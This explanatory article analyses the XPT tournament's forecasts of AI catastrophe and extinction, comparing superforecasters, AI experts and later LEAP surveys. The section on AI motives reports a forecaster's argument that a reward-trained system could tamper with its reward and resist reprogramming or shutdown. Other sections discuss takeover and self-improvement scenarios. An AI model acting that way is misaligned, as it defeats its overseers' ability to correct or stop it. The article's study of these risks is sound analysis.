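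The differences between the estimates for successive dates show only roughly when each group expected the danger, because the median forecaster for 2050 may not be the median forecaster for 2100. The AI experts' extinction estimate rises by about 0.05 percentage points a year between 2030 and 2050, and by about 0.04 a year after that, so they saw the 2030s and 2040s as slightly more dangerous than the later decades. The superforecasters' estimate rises almost five times as fast after 2050 as in the two decades before. Both patterns fit the dates by which the groups expected AI with a long list of advanced capabilities. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that these dates were 2046 for the experts and 2060 for the superforecasters.

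Other forecasters at the time also disagreed. Users of Metaculus, a public forecasting site, put AI catastrophe by 2100 at 3.99% and AI extinction at 1.9%. Both figures fall between those of the XPT's two groups. Samotsvety, a small team of forecasters, gave a 25% chance that AI with goals of its own would take over by 2100. That figure isn't comparable with the XPT's, because a takeover need not kill anyone, but it shows that practiced forecasters can be very worried about AI.

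### How far apart were the groups?

We can compare two probabilities by dividing one by the other or by subtracting, and in this case the two methods give opposite impressions:

| Date | Catastrophe: ratio | Catastrophe: difference | Extinction: ratio | Extinction: difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 35 | 0.34 points | 200 | 0.02 points |
| 2050 | 7 | 4.27 points | 37 | 1.07 points |
| 2100 | 6 | 9.87 points | 8 | 2.62 points |

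The experts' median estimate of the risk of extinction from AI was 200 times the superforecasters' for 2030 but only about 8 times for 2100. The absolute difference grew from about 0.02 percentage points to more than 2.5. For catastrophe by 2100, the experts' median was about 6 times the superforecasters'. Hadshar's summary gives ratios for 2100 that don't match these medians, around 4 for catastrophe and 10 for extinction.

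A cost-benefit analysis multiplies the chance of a loss by its size, so the gap between the groups' estimates should be measured in percentage points. With 8 billion people alive, their estimates of AI extinction differ by about 1.6 million expected deaths by 2030 and about 210 million by 2100. A government that weighs lives against the cost of saving them should therefore care much more about the disagreement over 2100, even though the ratio between the groups' estimates is far smaller for that date.

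Ratios are more useful when someone has set a limit on acceptable risk, because it then matters how many times over or under the limit an estimate is. Suppose a government will accept at most a 0.1% chance of human extinction from AI. Both medians are under that limit for 2030 and over it for 2100. For 2050, the superforecasters' median is about a third of the limit, while the experts' is 11 times the limit, so the government would have to decide which group to believe before it could say whether the risk was acceptable.

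The ratio for 2030 is also sensitive to tiny changes in the estimates. If the median superforecaster had answered 0.001% instead of 0.0001%, the ratio would have dropped from 200 to 20, while the difference in percentage points would have hardly changed. Few people have a clear sense of the difference between 1 in a million and 1 in 100,000, so no argument should rely much on the ratio of 200.

Clancy's study of the returns to science shows how the choice of group can reverse a conclusion. It concerns engineered viruses, but the same reasoning would apply to AI. Faster science makes people richer and healthier, but it may also let terrorists design a deadly pandemic sooner. Clancy calculated that if civilization itself is safe, the benefits outweigh the harm as long as the new dangers add less than about 0.15% a year to the death rate. The XPT experts' forecasts implied 20 times as many deaths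 a year as the superforecasters' did, but both were well under that limit, so the choice of group does not change the answer in this case.

The experts' forecasts give Clancy a yearly extinction risk 140 times as high as the superforecasters' do. With the experts' figure, speeding up science does more harm than good in one version of the model if the long-run future is worth more than 100 years of present welfare. If nothing else in the model changed, the superforecasters' figure would raise this break-even point proportionally, to about 14,000 years. Someone who values the future at 1,000 years of present welfare would oppose faster science if they trusted the experts and support it if they trusted the superforecasters. Clancy leans towards the superforecasters.

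The same test works for any decision about AI. If the calculation gives the same answer with either group's median, people can make the decision without settling which group is right.

### Medians, spread and margins of error

FRI reports medians instead of averages, which a single extreme answer can distort. In the first stage, one superforecaster gave a 21.9% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2030. Across 88 superforecasters, that answer alone is enough to raise the average to about 0.25%, which is 2,500 times the group's final median of 0.0001%.

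The standard deviation on this question looks strange for the same reason. FRI reported 2.6 percentage points, and a reader thought this must be a mistake because the charts showed no forecast above 10%. An FRI analyst explained that the figure was correct and that the charts cut off the most extreme answers. One answer of 21.9% among 87 zeros would produce a standard deviation of 2.3 points.

Researchers often use a geometric mean for numbers that differ by factors of a thousand, but it becomes zero if anyone answers 0%, and at least one superforecaster did so at every stage. FRI could have replaced the zeros with a tiny number, but the result would then have depended on the number it chose, whereas the median can be calculated without replacing them.

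The medians also look more precise than they are. With 88 people, the median is halfway between the 44th and 45th answers in order of size. If those answers were 0.25% and 0.5%, the median would be 0.38% after rounding, even if nobody gave that estimate.

A small change in who is counted can change the median considerably. Among the 78 superforecasters who also took the postmortem survey, the median estimate for human extinction from AI by 2100 was 0.225%. This was two-fifths lower than the median with the other ten superforecasters included, even though leaving out ten people can move the median by at most five places in the ranking. The AI experts' median fell from 3% to 2% when Hadshar counted only the 21 who took the survey.

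FRI's 95% confidence intervals, with upper ends only two to five times the lower ones, describe this kind of instability. A standard way to calculate such an interval is to put the forecasts in order and count outwards from the middle. For a group of $n$ people, the interval runs roughly between the forecasts at positions

$$\frac{n}{2}\pm 0.98\sqrt{n}.$$

With forecasts ranked from lowest to highest, the interval runs from about the 35th to the 54th of the 88 superforecasters, and from about the 10th to the 20th of the 29 AI experts. If the most worried third of either group had given estimates ten times higher, that group's interval would be the same.

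The interval also doesn't include each forecaster's own uncertainty. If all 88 superforecasters answered 1%, but each thought they could easily be wrong by a factor of ten, the interval would still run from 1% to 1%. Something similar happens in practice because people round their answers, and many identical answers near the middle make the interval narrower.

Information about a forecaster's doubts is lost even earlier, when the forecaster settles on a single number. Suppose Dana, the invented superforecaster, thinks the true risk is equally likely to be 0.01% or 2%, depending on whether a certain argument about AI is right. Dana's best single answer is about 1%, the same answer someone who is sure the risk is 1% would give. But the two should react very differently to new evidence about the argument. A future tournament could ask forecasters what they would answer if they learned their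 main argument was wrong.

### AI beside the other risks

The XPT asked about other threats in the same terms. These are the medians for 2100, mostly from Hadshar and from Karger's interview with Rodriguez and Harris:

| Cause | Catastrophe: superforecasters | Catastrophe: experts | Extinction: superforecasters | Extinction: experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 2.13% | 12% | 0.38% | 3% |
| Nuclear weapons | 4% | 8% | 0.074% | 0.55% |
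| Natural causes other than disease | 0.05% | 0.09% | 0.0043% | 0.004% |
| All causes | 9.05% | 20% | 1% | 6% |

The experts are AI specialists in the AI row, nuclear specialists in the nuclear row, and experts from every field combined in the last row, so the table doesn't show how any one group of experts ranked the risks.

The superforecasters, who do form a single group, thought nuclear weapons almost twice as likely as AI to cause a catastrophe but only a fifth as likely to cause extinction. Dividing their median for extinction by their median for catastrophe suggests that they expected about one in six AI catastrophes to end in extinction, compared with about one in 54 nuclear catastrophes. This is reasonable, because a nuclear war ends at some point and leaves survivors far from the targets, whereas a hostile AI system might keep looking for survivors.

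The superforecasters' ranking also depends on the date. AI is the biggest extinction risk in their forecasts for 2050 and 2100, but not for 2030. They thought nuclear extinction was ten times as likely as AI extinction by 2030. For 2050, they thought AI extinction was three times as likely as nuclear extinction, and for 2100, five times as likely.

The superforecasters' median estimates for extinction put nuclear risk at 17 times natural risk, fairly close to Ord's 10 times. But they put AI risk at 5 times nuclear risk, while Ord put it at 100 times. Hadshar writes that the superforecasters agreed with Ord on the ratios between AI, nuclear and natural risks, though not on how large the risks were, but this holds only for the ratio of nuclear to natural risk. Some of the difference in the AI ratio probably comes from Ord's wider definition, which adds more to AI risk than to nuclear risk.

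Ord and the superforecasters differed even more about engineered pathogens. Ord thought them about 33 times as dangerous as nuclear weapons, while the superforecasters thought nuclear weapons about 7 times as likely as engineered pathogens to cause extinction. Ord may have influenced the experts' AI estimates, but the nuclear experts clearly didn't copy his estimate for nuclear weapons. Their 0.55% is more than five times his 0.1%, even though his figure covers more outcomes and runs twenty years longer.

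The groups' estimates of extinction risk from natural causes, such as asteroids and solar flares, were almost identical. Karger had wondered beforehand whether the experts would be more worried about everything, perhaps because they were worse at judging small probabilities. In the interview, Karger took the agreement on natural causes as a sign that something else explained the disagreement about AI.

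The disease forecasts fit this pattern. According to *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?*, biology experts gave a 3% chance of a catastrophe from an engineered pathogen and superforecasters gave 0.8%. The groups were closer on natural pathogens, which have a long historical record. Superforecasters gave 1%, slightly higher than the experts' 0.85%.

But this agreement is weaker evidence of the experts' good judgment than it may seem, because geologists and astronomers have published estimates of how often large asteroids hit the Earth. Two groups that use the same published figure will agree regardless of how well they judge small probabilities without one. The agreement does rule out the possibility that experts simply add a few percentage points to their estimate for every frightening question.

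### Figures that people mix up

People sometimes cite the all-cause extinction estimates of 1% and 6% as estimates of AI risk. Even Karger confused the two in the interview with Rodriguez and Harris, first correctly giving the AI extinction figures as 0.38% and 3%, then later recalling them as "6% for AI experts and 1% for superforecasters".

The total extinction risk is easy to mistake for the AI risk, partly because AI was the largest single part of the total and partly because the same two numbers appear in the postmortem survey as estimates of extinction by 2100 if advanced AI arrives by 2070. The mistake doubles the experts' estimate of AI risk and multiplies the superforecasters' by more than two and a half. A citation of the XPT is harder to misread if it states the cause, threshold, date and group, as in "AI experts gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100."

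The superforecasters' medians for catastrophe from nuclear weapons, AI, disease and other natural causes add up to about 8%, close to the 9.05% they gave separately for catastrophe from all causes. Their extinction forecasts were less consistent, with a total about twice the sum of the parts. This is one reason to trust the all-cause catastrophe figures of 9% and 20% a little more than the extinction figures.

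### How they would spend money

In surveys before and after the tournament, the organizers also asked everyone how they would divide resources among the risks. In one question they had an extra $10,000 to spend, and in another they had 100 new researchers who could work in any field. In a third, they had to imagine that nobody was yet spending anything on preventing catastrophes and divide up $50 billion.

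Hadshar reports that both groups gave AI the largest share on all three questions in both surveys, except when the superforecasters divided the $50 billion after the tournament. In that case, they gave the most to nuclear risk and the second most to AI. Both groups gave AI a smaller share of the $50 billion than of the extra money or researchers.

A likely explanation is that participants thought AI safety was underfunded. Governments have spent decades and large sums on arms control, while few people worked on AI safety in 2022, so another $10,000 might do more good in AI safety even if nuclear war was the more likely catastrophe. The $50 billion question sets aside existing spending, and the superforecasters' final answer to it matches their view that a nuclear catastrophe was about twice as likely as an AI catastrophe.

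People who gave AI extinction a 0.38% chance chose the same priority as people who gave it 3%. This is possible because dividing a fixed sum depends only on how the risks compare with each other. Someone who thinks every risk is an eighth as large as the experts do would divide the $10,000 the same way. The groups could still disagree about whether the world should spend $1 billion or $100 billion on these risks, or whether the money would do more good in malaria clinics.

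The answers are still useful to a foundation that has already set aside a budget for catastrophic risks, because it can support work on AI without first deciding which group is right about the probabilities. A future survey could let respondents give some of the money to ordinary charities, which would show how much each group thinks these risks matter compared with other causes.

### Have comparable groups answered again?

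The closest thing to a repeat of the tournament is the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a regular survey that FRI runs. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a carefully chosen group of 339 experts from industry, universities and government policy. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* describes LEAP as a three-year project, which will let researchers follow how opinion changes.

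In its ninth round, from 19 May to 10 June 2026, LEAP asked experts about the risk of an AI catastrophe, using the same threshold as the XPT. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives their median forecasts for two scenarios: a slow one, in which AI remains a capable assistant to human workers, and a rapid one, in which it matches or beats the best people at mental and physical tasks by 2030. The institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) gives the experts' overall medians, along with forecasts by AI models.

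| Who forecast an AI catastrophe, and when | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| XPT superforecasters, October 2022 | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| XPT AI experts, October 2022 | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| LEAP experts, May–June 2026 | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |
| LEAP experts, if AI progress is slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| LEAP experts, if AI progress is rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |
| Four AI models, September 2026 | 0.47% | 6% | 12.3% |

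The LEAP experts' estimate for 2100 was 5%, less than half the XPT experts' 12%. Their estimate stayed below 12% even when they assumed rapid progress. This is surprising because AI had advanced much faster since 2022 than either XPT group expected.

The drop doesn't necessarily mean that experts have become less worried. About 30 volunteers answered in 2022, many of whom had probably worried about AI before they applied, while LEAP chose a much larger panel. XPT participants also had months of discussion, whereas LEAP's respondents filled in a survey. LEAP's question was about deaths "directly caused by AI", which may have led some people to leave out a terrorist attack in which AI only helped. The change of people is the most likely reason for the drop, but the only way to confirm it would be to ask the original participants the original question again.

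The XPT experts' estimate of 0.35% by 2030 covered a little over eight years from October 2022, while the LEAP experts' 0.3% covered only four and a half years from June 2026. Spread evenly, the risk is about 0.04% a year for the XPT experts and nearly 0.07% for the LEAP experts. The LEAP experts therefore estimated a higher annual risk in the near term, but a much lower risk over the century.

The LEAP experts also gave a lower chance of a catastrophe from any cause by 2100, at 10% compared with the XPT experts' 20%. AI could account for most of that drop. The median LEAP expert attributed about two-thirds of all catastrophic risk this century to AI if progress is rapid, and roughly 30% if it is slow.

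LEAP also included superforecasters, who on one question gave a 70% chance that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050. The experts gave 62%. That threshold is far lower than the XPT's, but the result suggests that superforecasters don't simply dismiss harm from AI. In 2022, they may have mainly doubted that the harm could become as large as the XPT's thresholds.

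None of these 2026 figures concerns extinction, so they don't update the XPT's extinction forecasts of 0.38% and 3%. In a 2023 follow-up, the Forecasting Research Institute asked about existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 and found a much wider gap, with the concerned group at 20% and the skeptics at 0.12%. But it had picked the participants because they disagreed, and it defined the outcome more broadly than the XPT had.

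Estimates reported in the press also use different thresholds. International Business Times' *Scientists Were Asked About Top AI-Related Risks* (2026) reported a 20% estimate for the next five years, but the study counted any "catastrophic" harm to humanity or a million deaths, which is about 1/800 of the XPT's threshold.

The AI models' forecasts come closest to those of the XPT's experts. FRI asked GPT-6 Astra, Fable 5.1, Opus 5 and GPT-5.5 Pro for forecasts on 10 September 2026 and took the median. The models gave 12.3% for an AI catastrophe by 2100, compared with the XPT experts' 12%, and 19% for a catastrophe from any cause, compared with the experts' 20%. This match is poor evidence that the experts were right, because the XPT's results have been online since 2023 and are very likely in the models' training data, though the models may have reached these numbers by their own reasoning.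 Their forecasts for 2050 ranged from 1.5% for Opus 5 to 7.5% for GPT-6 Astra.

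## What the teams argued about AI risk

The AI experts' median forecast for human extinction from AI by 2100 was eight times the superforecasters'. The teams' written rationales, which all predate ChatGPT, show what people expected to happen. Each team summarized its members' main arguments for higher and lower forecasts, and Hadshar sorted these into six disputes, with quotations from nine teams. The two central disputes were whether advanced AI would arrive in time and whether it would have the means to kill so many people. The other four concerned its motives, how suddenly it might appear, whether its aims would match ours, and how much power people would give it.

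The final teams contained both superforecasters and experts, so a quotation rarely reveals which group its author belonged to.

### Would advanced AI arrive in time?

Many skeptics doubted that bigger versions of the systems of 2022 would ever become artificial general intelligence (AGI). They questioned the scaling laws, the observed pattern in which AI models improve steadily as developers add computing power and data. "The current AI research is a dead end for AGI," one team wrote. Others expected AGI to need at least one scientific breakthrough, whose timing nobody could predict. Skeptics also pointed out that AI enthusiasts such as the inventor Ray Kurzweil had made bold predictions that proved wrong. One team thought that governments, criminals and protesters would attack AI systems, for example by poisoning their training data, which would slow the whole field.

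Participants with higher forecasts pointed to recent advances in AI. One listed PaLM, Minerva, AlphaCode and Imagen, new systems that could write text, solve mathematics problems, write programs and make pictures. This participant argued that ten years earlier, most researchers would have thought such abilities very unlikely by 2022. Another team noted, in a rationale that Hadshar quotes, that the Metaculus forecast date for a weak form of AGI had moved six years closer in a single year.

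One side pointed to the past 75 years, when enthusiasts had mostly expected too much of AI, and the other to the last few years, when forecasters had mostly expected too little. One team thought its members disagreed mainly about which record to extend. On the questions that resolved by mid-2025, both groups had underestimated AI's progress. This favors the recent record, but three years of results can't rule out a slowdown later.

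### Could AI kill nearly everyone?

Perhaps the most common argument for a low extinction forecast was that, as one team wrote, "it would be extremely difficult to kill everyone." Some tribes have no outside contact, about two million people live in the Sahara, and others live on small islands or in remote parts of Papua New Guinea. One team compared such people to raccoons, arguing that an AI system at war with humanity would have no reason to exterminate either.

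This argument applies to extinction but hardly at all to catastrophe, because an engineered disease or a nuclear war could kill a tenth of humanity without reaching any of these places.

The argument that isolated people would survive is strongest for an AI system that kills people on purpose. Some teams described systems that would kill everyone as a side effect, such as one that removes oxygen from the atmosphere to stop metal from corroding, or one that cools the planet because computers run better in the cold. Isolation wouldn't protect anyone from either. But changing the atmosphere is a huge project, and people would have time to notice and resist. One team similarly argued that if an AI system tried to gain control of mines, robots and chip factories, the armed forces of several nuclear powers would probably attack it before it finished.

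The teams argued more about particular weapons when they discussed catastrophe. Many forecasters mentioned a pathogen that AI had designed or released. One team replied that making a new pathogen takes a lot of laboratory work as well as intelligence, and that the AI system might need help from the people it meant to kill. Another thought AI could speed up the design of vaccines and antidotes, but admitted that producing enough of them would take time. The objection about laboratory work is weaker if a terrorist group is using the AI, because the group can do the experiments itself.

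### Would it have a reason to?

One team's AI expert gave a detailed account of how an AI system could turn against people without hating them. Developers train some systems by giving them a numerical reward for doing well. The argument then runs as follows:

1. A capable enough system finds that tampering with the reward is easier than earning it.
2. People who noticed the tampering would want to reprogram the system or shut it down.
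3. The system can foresee this, and either change would cost it future reward.
4. It can protect its reward only by making sure that people can't interfere.

The team added that the system might keep turning matter into computers to store an ever larger reward, until people had nothing left to live on.

Skeptics replied that AI systems were unlikely to have "ill intent", that they might see us as ants, or that they would rather control people than kill them because people are useful. They also suggested that AI would look for resources in space, where they are far more plentiful. The first reply misses the expert's argument, which doesn't involve ill intent. The reply about space doesn't explain why a system would leave the Earth alone when its resources are so much closer. The point about people being useful is better, at least while the system needs them to run its power stations.

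A better objection would have questioned the argument's first step, the assumption that training on rewards produces a system that wants the reward itself. Training might instead produce a system that wants to do the tasks, or one with no lasting aims. No one raises this objection in the quotations that Hadshar published.

### Would people stay in control?

Several teams described AI that improves itself. In this scenario, a system about as good as people at AI research designs a better system, which designs a better one still, and people may have little time to react. One team guessed that this would begin after computing power had grown by a further factor of between a hundred thousand and a quadrillion, or after equivalent improvements in algorithms.

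Hadshar lists no main arguments against a sudden jump. The closest is a doubt some teams raised about timing. They said that progress may bring diminishing returns and that the last part may be the hardest.

The teams also disagreed about alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the aims that people intend. Skeptics said that the field was growing, and one team warned that forecasters tend to underestimate "defense" when they have no history to draw on. Others thought AI systems could monitor one another. To support the case for concern, one team cited a tournament on the website Hypermind, where forecasters had predicted too little progress on most AI tests but too much on the only one related to safety. This fits the claim that safety research was falling behind, but the team called it an isolated data point.

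The dispute about handing power to AI was mostly about human behavior. "A human will always be kept in the loop," one team wrote. Another argued that armed forces had no reason to give AI control of nuclear weapons, because missiles take so long to arrive that faster decisions wouldn't help. The team that expected a human in the loop also recorded the opposite view, that armed forces were already looking for ways to respond faster to a suspected nuclear attack. This view is more convincing, because a president may have only minutes to decide whether a warning is real, so generals could well want a faster system even if it made the world less safe.

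Some participants worried that, outside the armed forces, people would gradually hand over decisions to AI because it was convenient. Skeptics expected governments to regulate AI if it became dangerous, while the pessimists on one team "did not seem to think that regulation was possible". Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that participants differed more about regulation and risk than about what AI would be able to do.

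### How far to trust the summaries

The teams summarized their own discussions of these arguments in rationales, which FRI's staff then summarized. Hadshar's footnotes quote the rationales directly, and comparing these quotes with the staff's summaries reveals some problems in the summaries.

Hadshar notes three arguments that the teams filed under the wrong side. For instance, they listed the AI system that cools the planet as a reason for a lower forecast. Some of Hadshar's labels don't fit either. One label is that an AI system may need to succeed only once, but the quotation for it, "all it takes is one careless actor to create such an AI", is about developers. The list of ways AI could cause a catastrophe also cites passages in which a team explained why nanomachines and new pathogens probably wouldn't work.

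The summaries are good evidence that somebody made each argument, but they don't reliably show how common it was, because they seldom give numbers and quote one team more than any other. They also can't show which arguments determined people's forecasts, since a forecaster may have chosen a number first and looked for reasons afterwards.

### When the groups expected advanced AI

The forecasts about AI's progress show more precisely where the groups parted. Hadshar, in *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*, gives these medians, some from the tournament and some from the postmortem survey:

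| Forecast | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| Year advanced AI arrives | 2060 (about 33 people) | 2046 (9 people) |
| 90% range for that year | 2035 to 2120 | 2029 to 2100 |
| Nick Bostrom says AGI exists by 2050 | 20.5% (about 30) | 46% (5) |
| Nick Bostrom says AGI exists by 2100 | 74.8% (about 30) | 87% (5) |
| A year of growth above 15% by 2100, tournament | 2.75% (34) | 25% (5) |
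| A year of growth above 15% by 2100, postmortem survey | 3% (78) | 5% (23) |
| AGI by 2070, postmortem survey | 13% (78) | 20% (23) |

"Advanced AI" here means a single system that can hold up in a two-hour conversation with judges trying to expose it as a machine, answer questions well across many fields, solve programming problems like those in job interviews, and learn the video game Montezuma's Revenge within 100 hours of play. The groups' dates for advanced AI were only 14 years apart, and both ranges cover most of the century. Karger gave Rodriguez and Harris similar dates for when AI would have written three New York Times bestsellers, 2038 for the experts and 2050 for the superforecasters.

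The growth question was whether the world economy would ever produce at least 15% more in a year than in its best previous year. A recovery from a crash therefore wouldn't count. At that rate, the economy would double every five years. Karger called the gap between the groups on this question a sign of "a key mechanism" behind their disagreement about risk. Superforecasters may have expected capable AI to spread through the economy slowly and under regulation.

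But the AI experts' 25% comes from only five people. In the postmortem survey, 23 AI experts gave a median of 5%, close to the superforecasters' 3%. Survey respondents weren't competing for prizes or discussing their answers, so they may have thought less carefully. Even so, the fivefold drop when more people answered is a good reason not to rely much on the 25% figure.

The two groups' dates for advanced AI look odd next to their later answers about AGI. The median superforecaster gave advanced AI a 50% chance by 2060, but gave AGI only a 13% chance by 2070. The definitions explain at least part of this gap, because the survey defined AGI as AI that can cheaply replace human labor or change the world as profoundly. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* criticizes Metaculus tests similar to those for advanced AI because a system could pass them and still be unable to do most remote jobs.

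The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) asked about AGI again in the spring of 2026, in its regular LEAP survey, using a definition that was much harder to meet. A system has to outperform 90% of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of their useful non-physical tasks, and cost no more than five times as much as they do. More than half of the LEAP panel must also agree that such a system exists. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that the median expert and the median superforecaster both gave this an 80% chance of happening before 2100. Assuming it happens, the median date was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters.

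These dates leave out the 20% chance that AGI doesn't arrive this century. With that chance included, the total probability reaches 50% in the year when 62.5% of the remaining 80% has accumulated. Assuming AGI arrives by 2100, the experts gave a 50% chance that it arrives by 2050 and a 75% chance by 2065, which puts that year at about 2057. If the superforecasters' forecasts were spread out in the same way, theirs would be about 2054.

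| Group | Advanced AI, asked in 2022 | AGI, asked in 2026 (adjusted) |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 2060 | About 2054 |
| Experts | 2046 | About 2057 |

The superforecasters gave an earlier date in 2026 than in 2022, even though the goal was harder, so they almost certainly expected faster progress. The experts gave a later date, which could be entirely because the goal was harder, or because LEAP chose different people.

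### What if AGI arrives by 2070?

Here are the postmortem medians for human extinction if AGI arrives by 2070, next to the same groups' tournament forecasts for extinction from AI:

| Question | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction from AI by 2100 | 0.225% | 2% |
| Extinction by 2100, if AGI arrives by 2070 | 1% | 6% |
| Extinction by 2200, if AGI arrives by 2070 | 3% | 7% |

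If both groups assume AGI arrives by the same date, the ratio between their forecasts falls from about nine to six, so most of the gap remains. Extending the forecast deadline to 2200 reduces the ratio to just over two. The superforecasters placed most of the danger from AGI between 2100 and 2200, while the AI experts placed most of it before 2100.

We can check whether the forecasts for 2100 fit together. The total chance of extinction from AI must be at least as large as the part that comes from AGI arriving by 2070:

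$$P(\text{extinction}) \ge P(\text{AGI by 2070}) \times P(\text{extinction if AGI by 2070}).$$

Someone who held both of the superforecasters' views, a 0.225% risk overall and a 1% risk if AGI arrives, could give AGI by 2070 at most about a 23% chance (0.225 ÷ 1). A higher chance would push the overall risk above 0.225%. For the AI experts, the limit is about 33% (2 ÷ 6). When asked directly, the superforecasters said 13% and the AI experts said 20%, both below these limits.

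The limits are less strict than they look, because the survey question counted extinction from any cause. If AI accounted for only half of the superforecasters' 1%, the limit would be 45% instead of 23%.

Medians also don't have to obey a rule that binds each person. Here are three invented forecasters who think AI can cause extinction only if AGI arrives by 2070:

| Forecaster | AGI by 2070 | Extinction if AGI arrives | Extinction from AI |
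|---|---|---|---|
| Eva | 90% | 0.1% | 0.09% |
| Farid | 50% | 1% | 0.5% |
| Gita | 2% | 10% | 0.2% |
| Median | 50% | 1% | 0.2% |

Each forecaster is consistent, since the last number is the product of the other two. But the two extinction medians suggest a limit of 20% on the probability of AGI, and the median for AGI is 50%. The AGI median comes from Gita and the extinction medians come from Farid, so no forecaster gave all three numbers. A group's medians could therefore break the limit even if nobody had made a mistake, and could stay within it even if many people had.

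Some inconsistencies show up in the medians. The survey defined "transformative AI" as a year of growth above 15% and asked for the chance of it by 2070. It separately asked for the chance of such a year by 2100, which can't be lower. Yet the superforecasters' medians were 3.8% by 2070 and 3% by 2100, and the AI experts' were 15% and 5%. If everyone in a group had given at least as high a chance for 2100 as for 2070, the group's median for 2100 would have been at least as high too. The same number of people answered both questions, so if they were the same people, some in each group contradicted themselves.

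## How far the two groups moved towards each other

At the start of the tournament, when participants were still forecasting alone, the median AI expert gave a 6% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.5%. By the end of October, the medians were 3% and 0.38%. The gap narrowed only because the experts' median halved. The superforecasters' median also fell, by about a quarter, which on its own would have widened the gap slightly.

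Karger gave the first-stage medians in the interview with Rodriguez and Harris. They are worth checking against the tournament's data before using them, because Karger misremembered the final AI medians later in the same conversation. The journal article has a replication package, according to *Deep Analysis*.

Karger also said that the groups had moved closer on AI-caused extinction by 2050 and, to some extent, on extinction from all causes, but gave no first-stage figures for either. Large gaps remained on both.

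### Three measures of the same change

| AI extinction by 2100 | First stage | Final | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI experts' median | 6% | 3% | 50% |
| Superforecasters' median | 0.5% | 0.38% | 24% |
| Gap in percentage points | 5.5 | 2.6 | 52% |
| Ratio of the medians | 12 | 7.9 | 34% |
| Gap in log-odds | 2.54 | 2.09 | 18% |

The gap between the two medians halved in percentage points. With 8 billion people alive, it fell from about 440 million expected deaths to about 210 million, which is a big change for anyone doing a cost-benefit analysis.

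The change looks smaller as a ratio. Karger rounded both ratios and told Rodriguez and Harris that the groups had gone from "a 10x difference to a 10x difference", and that someone who cares only about ratios would not see much convergence.

Log-odds need some explanation. The odds of an event are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, so a 6% forecast means odds of 6 to 94. The log-odds are the natural logarithm of that number:

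$$L(p)=\ln\frac{p}{1-p}.$$

A forecast of 50% has log-odds of 0, and lower forecasts have negative log-odds. The experts' log-odds fell from −2.75 to −3.48, and the superforecasters' fell from −5.29 to −5.57.

This scale is useful because a piece of evidence should move everyone the same distance on it, wherever they start. Under Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability, evidence that is twice as likely to appear if the event is coming as if it is not adds ln 2, or about 0.69, to anyone's log-odds. Evidence that is half as likely subtracts the same amount. The experts' median fell by 0.72, roughly the effect of one piece of evidence of the second kind. They would have needed almost three more moves of that size to reach the superforecasters.

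A gap measured in percentage points can shrink even when two groups are no closer to agreeing. Suppose both groups had halved their forecasts, the experts from 6% to 3% and the superforecasters from 0.5% to 0.25%. The gap would also have halved, from 5.5 points to 2.75. But the experts would still have thought extinction 12 times as likely as the superforecasters did, and the gap in log-odds would hardly have changed.

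So it is fair to say either that the gap halved, measured in percentage points, or that there was hardly any convergence, since more than four-fifths of the disagreement remained in log-odds. Percentage points are the better measure for deciding how much to spend on AI safety, while log-odds are better for judging whether the groups persuaded each other.

### Was it persuasion?

Karger said the p-value for the narrowing was under 0.05, meaning that chance alone would produce a narrowing this large less than 5% of the time. But Karger said this holds only if the forecasts are independent of one another, and advised against putting much weight on the result.

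The forecasts weren't independent, because teammates read the same comments and may have moved together. Suppose each team had two of the 30 or so AI experts, and half of the variation in how far the experts moved was shared by teammates. The margin of error would then be about 22% wider than a formula that assumes independence gives, and a p-value of 0.04 would become about 0.09.

Some convergence could also appear by chance, because two outcomes, three dates and four causes (AI, nuclear weapons, natural causes and all causes together) make 24 comparisons. Even if the groups had not converged on any of them, we would expect about one p-value below 0.05. This is less of a concern for AI extinction by 2100 than for an obscure question, because the groups disagreed so much about AI that it was an obvious question to examine. The narrowing for 2050 adds little support, because a person who lowers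 their forecast for 2100 will usually lower the one for 2050 too.

Dropout could have changed the medians even if no one changed their mind. For example, if seven hypothetical experts answered 0.5%, 1%, 3%, 6%, 8%, 10% and 20%, their median would be 6%. If the two most worried experts left, the median would drop to 3%, the same fall as in the XPT.

This probably isn't the main explanation. About half of all the experts left early, yet the final median for AI extinction covers 29 of the 32 AI experts, so it almost certainly includes the last forecasts of people who had left. Three missing people could shift the median by only a place or two in the ranking, though with so few experts even that can matter. But the forecasts of people who left stayed where they were when they stopped, so the experts who took part to the end may have moved further than the medians suggest.

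A better test would take only the AI experts who forecast in both the first and last stages, and count how many lowered their forecasts, how many raised them and how many left them unchanged. If 15 lowered their forecasts and three raised them, we could be fairly confident that opinion had shifted. If only four lowered them and three raised them, the fall in the median would depend on a few people who happened to be near the middle.

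Even if the shift was real, something outside the tournament might have caused it. Karger suggested that the news could have reassured the experts, because people were paying more attention to AI safety at the time. That is possible, but impressive new AI systems also came out in 2022, and they would have worried many of the same people. The superforecasters could read the same news, and their median fell by a quarter. If the same cause lowered the experts' median by a quarter, the experts would have ended at about 4.6%. The shared cause would then account for a little under half of the narrowing in percentage points, and only the further fall from 4.6% to 3% would need an explanation that applies to the experts alone.

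Experts from other fields, rather than superforecasters, may have led the AI experts to lower their forecasts. The AI experts worked with these other experts before they met any superforecasters, so their median may already have fallen by the end of that stage. The medians from the first and last stages don't show when it fell.

The experts may also have lowered their forecasts because superforecasters outnumbered them. In a hypothetical team of eight superforecasters at 0.5% and four experts at 6%, the median forecast is 0.5%. If everyone moved towards that median, the experts would lower their forecasts and the superforecasters would keep theirs, even if nobody offered an argument. The actual changes were quite close to this pattern.

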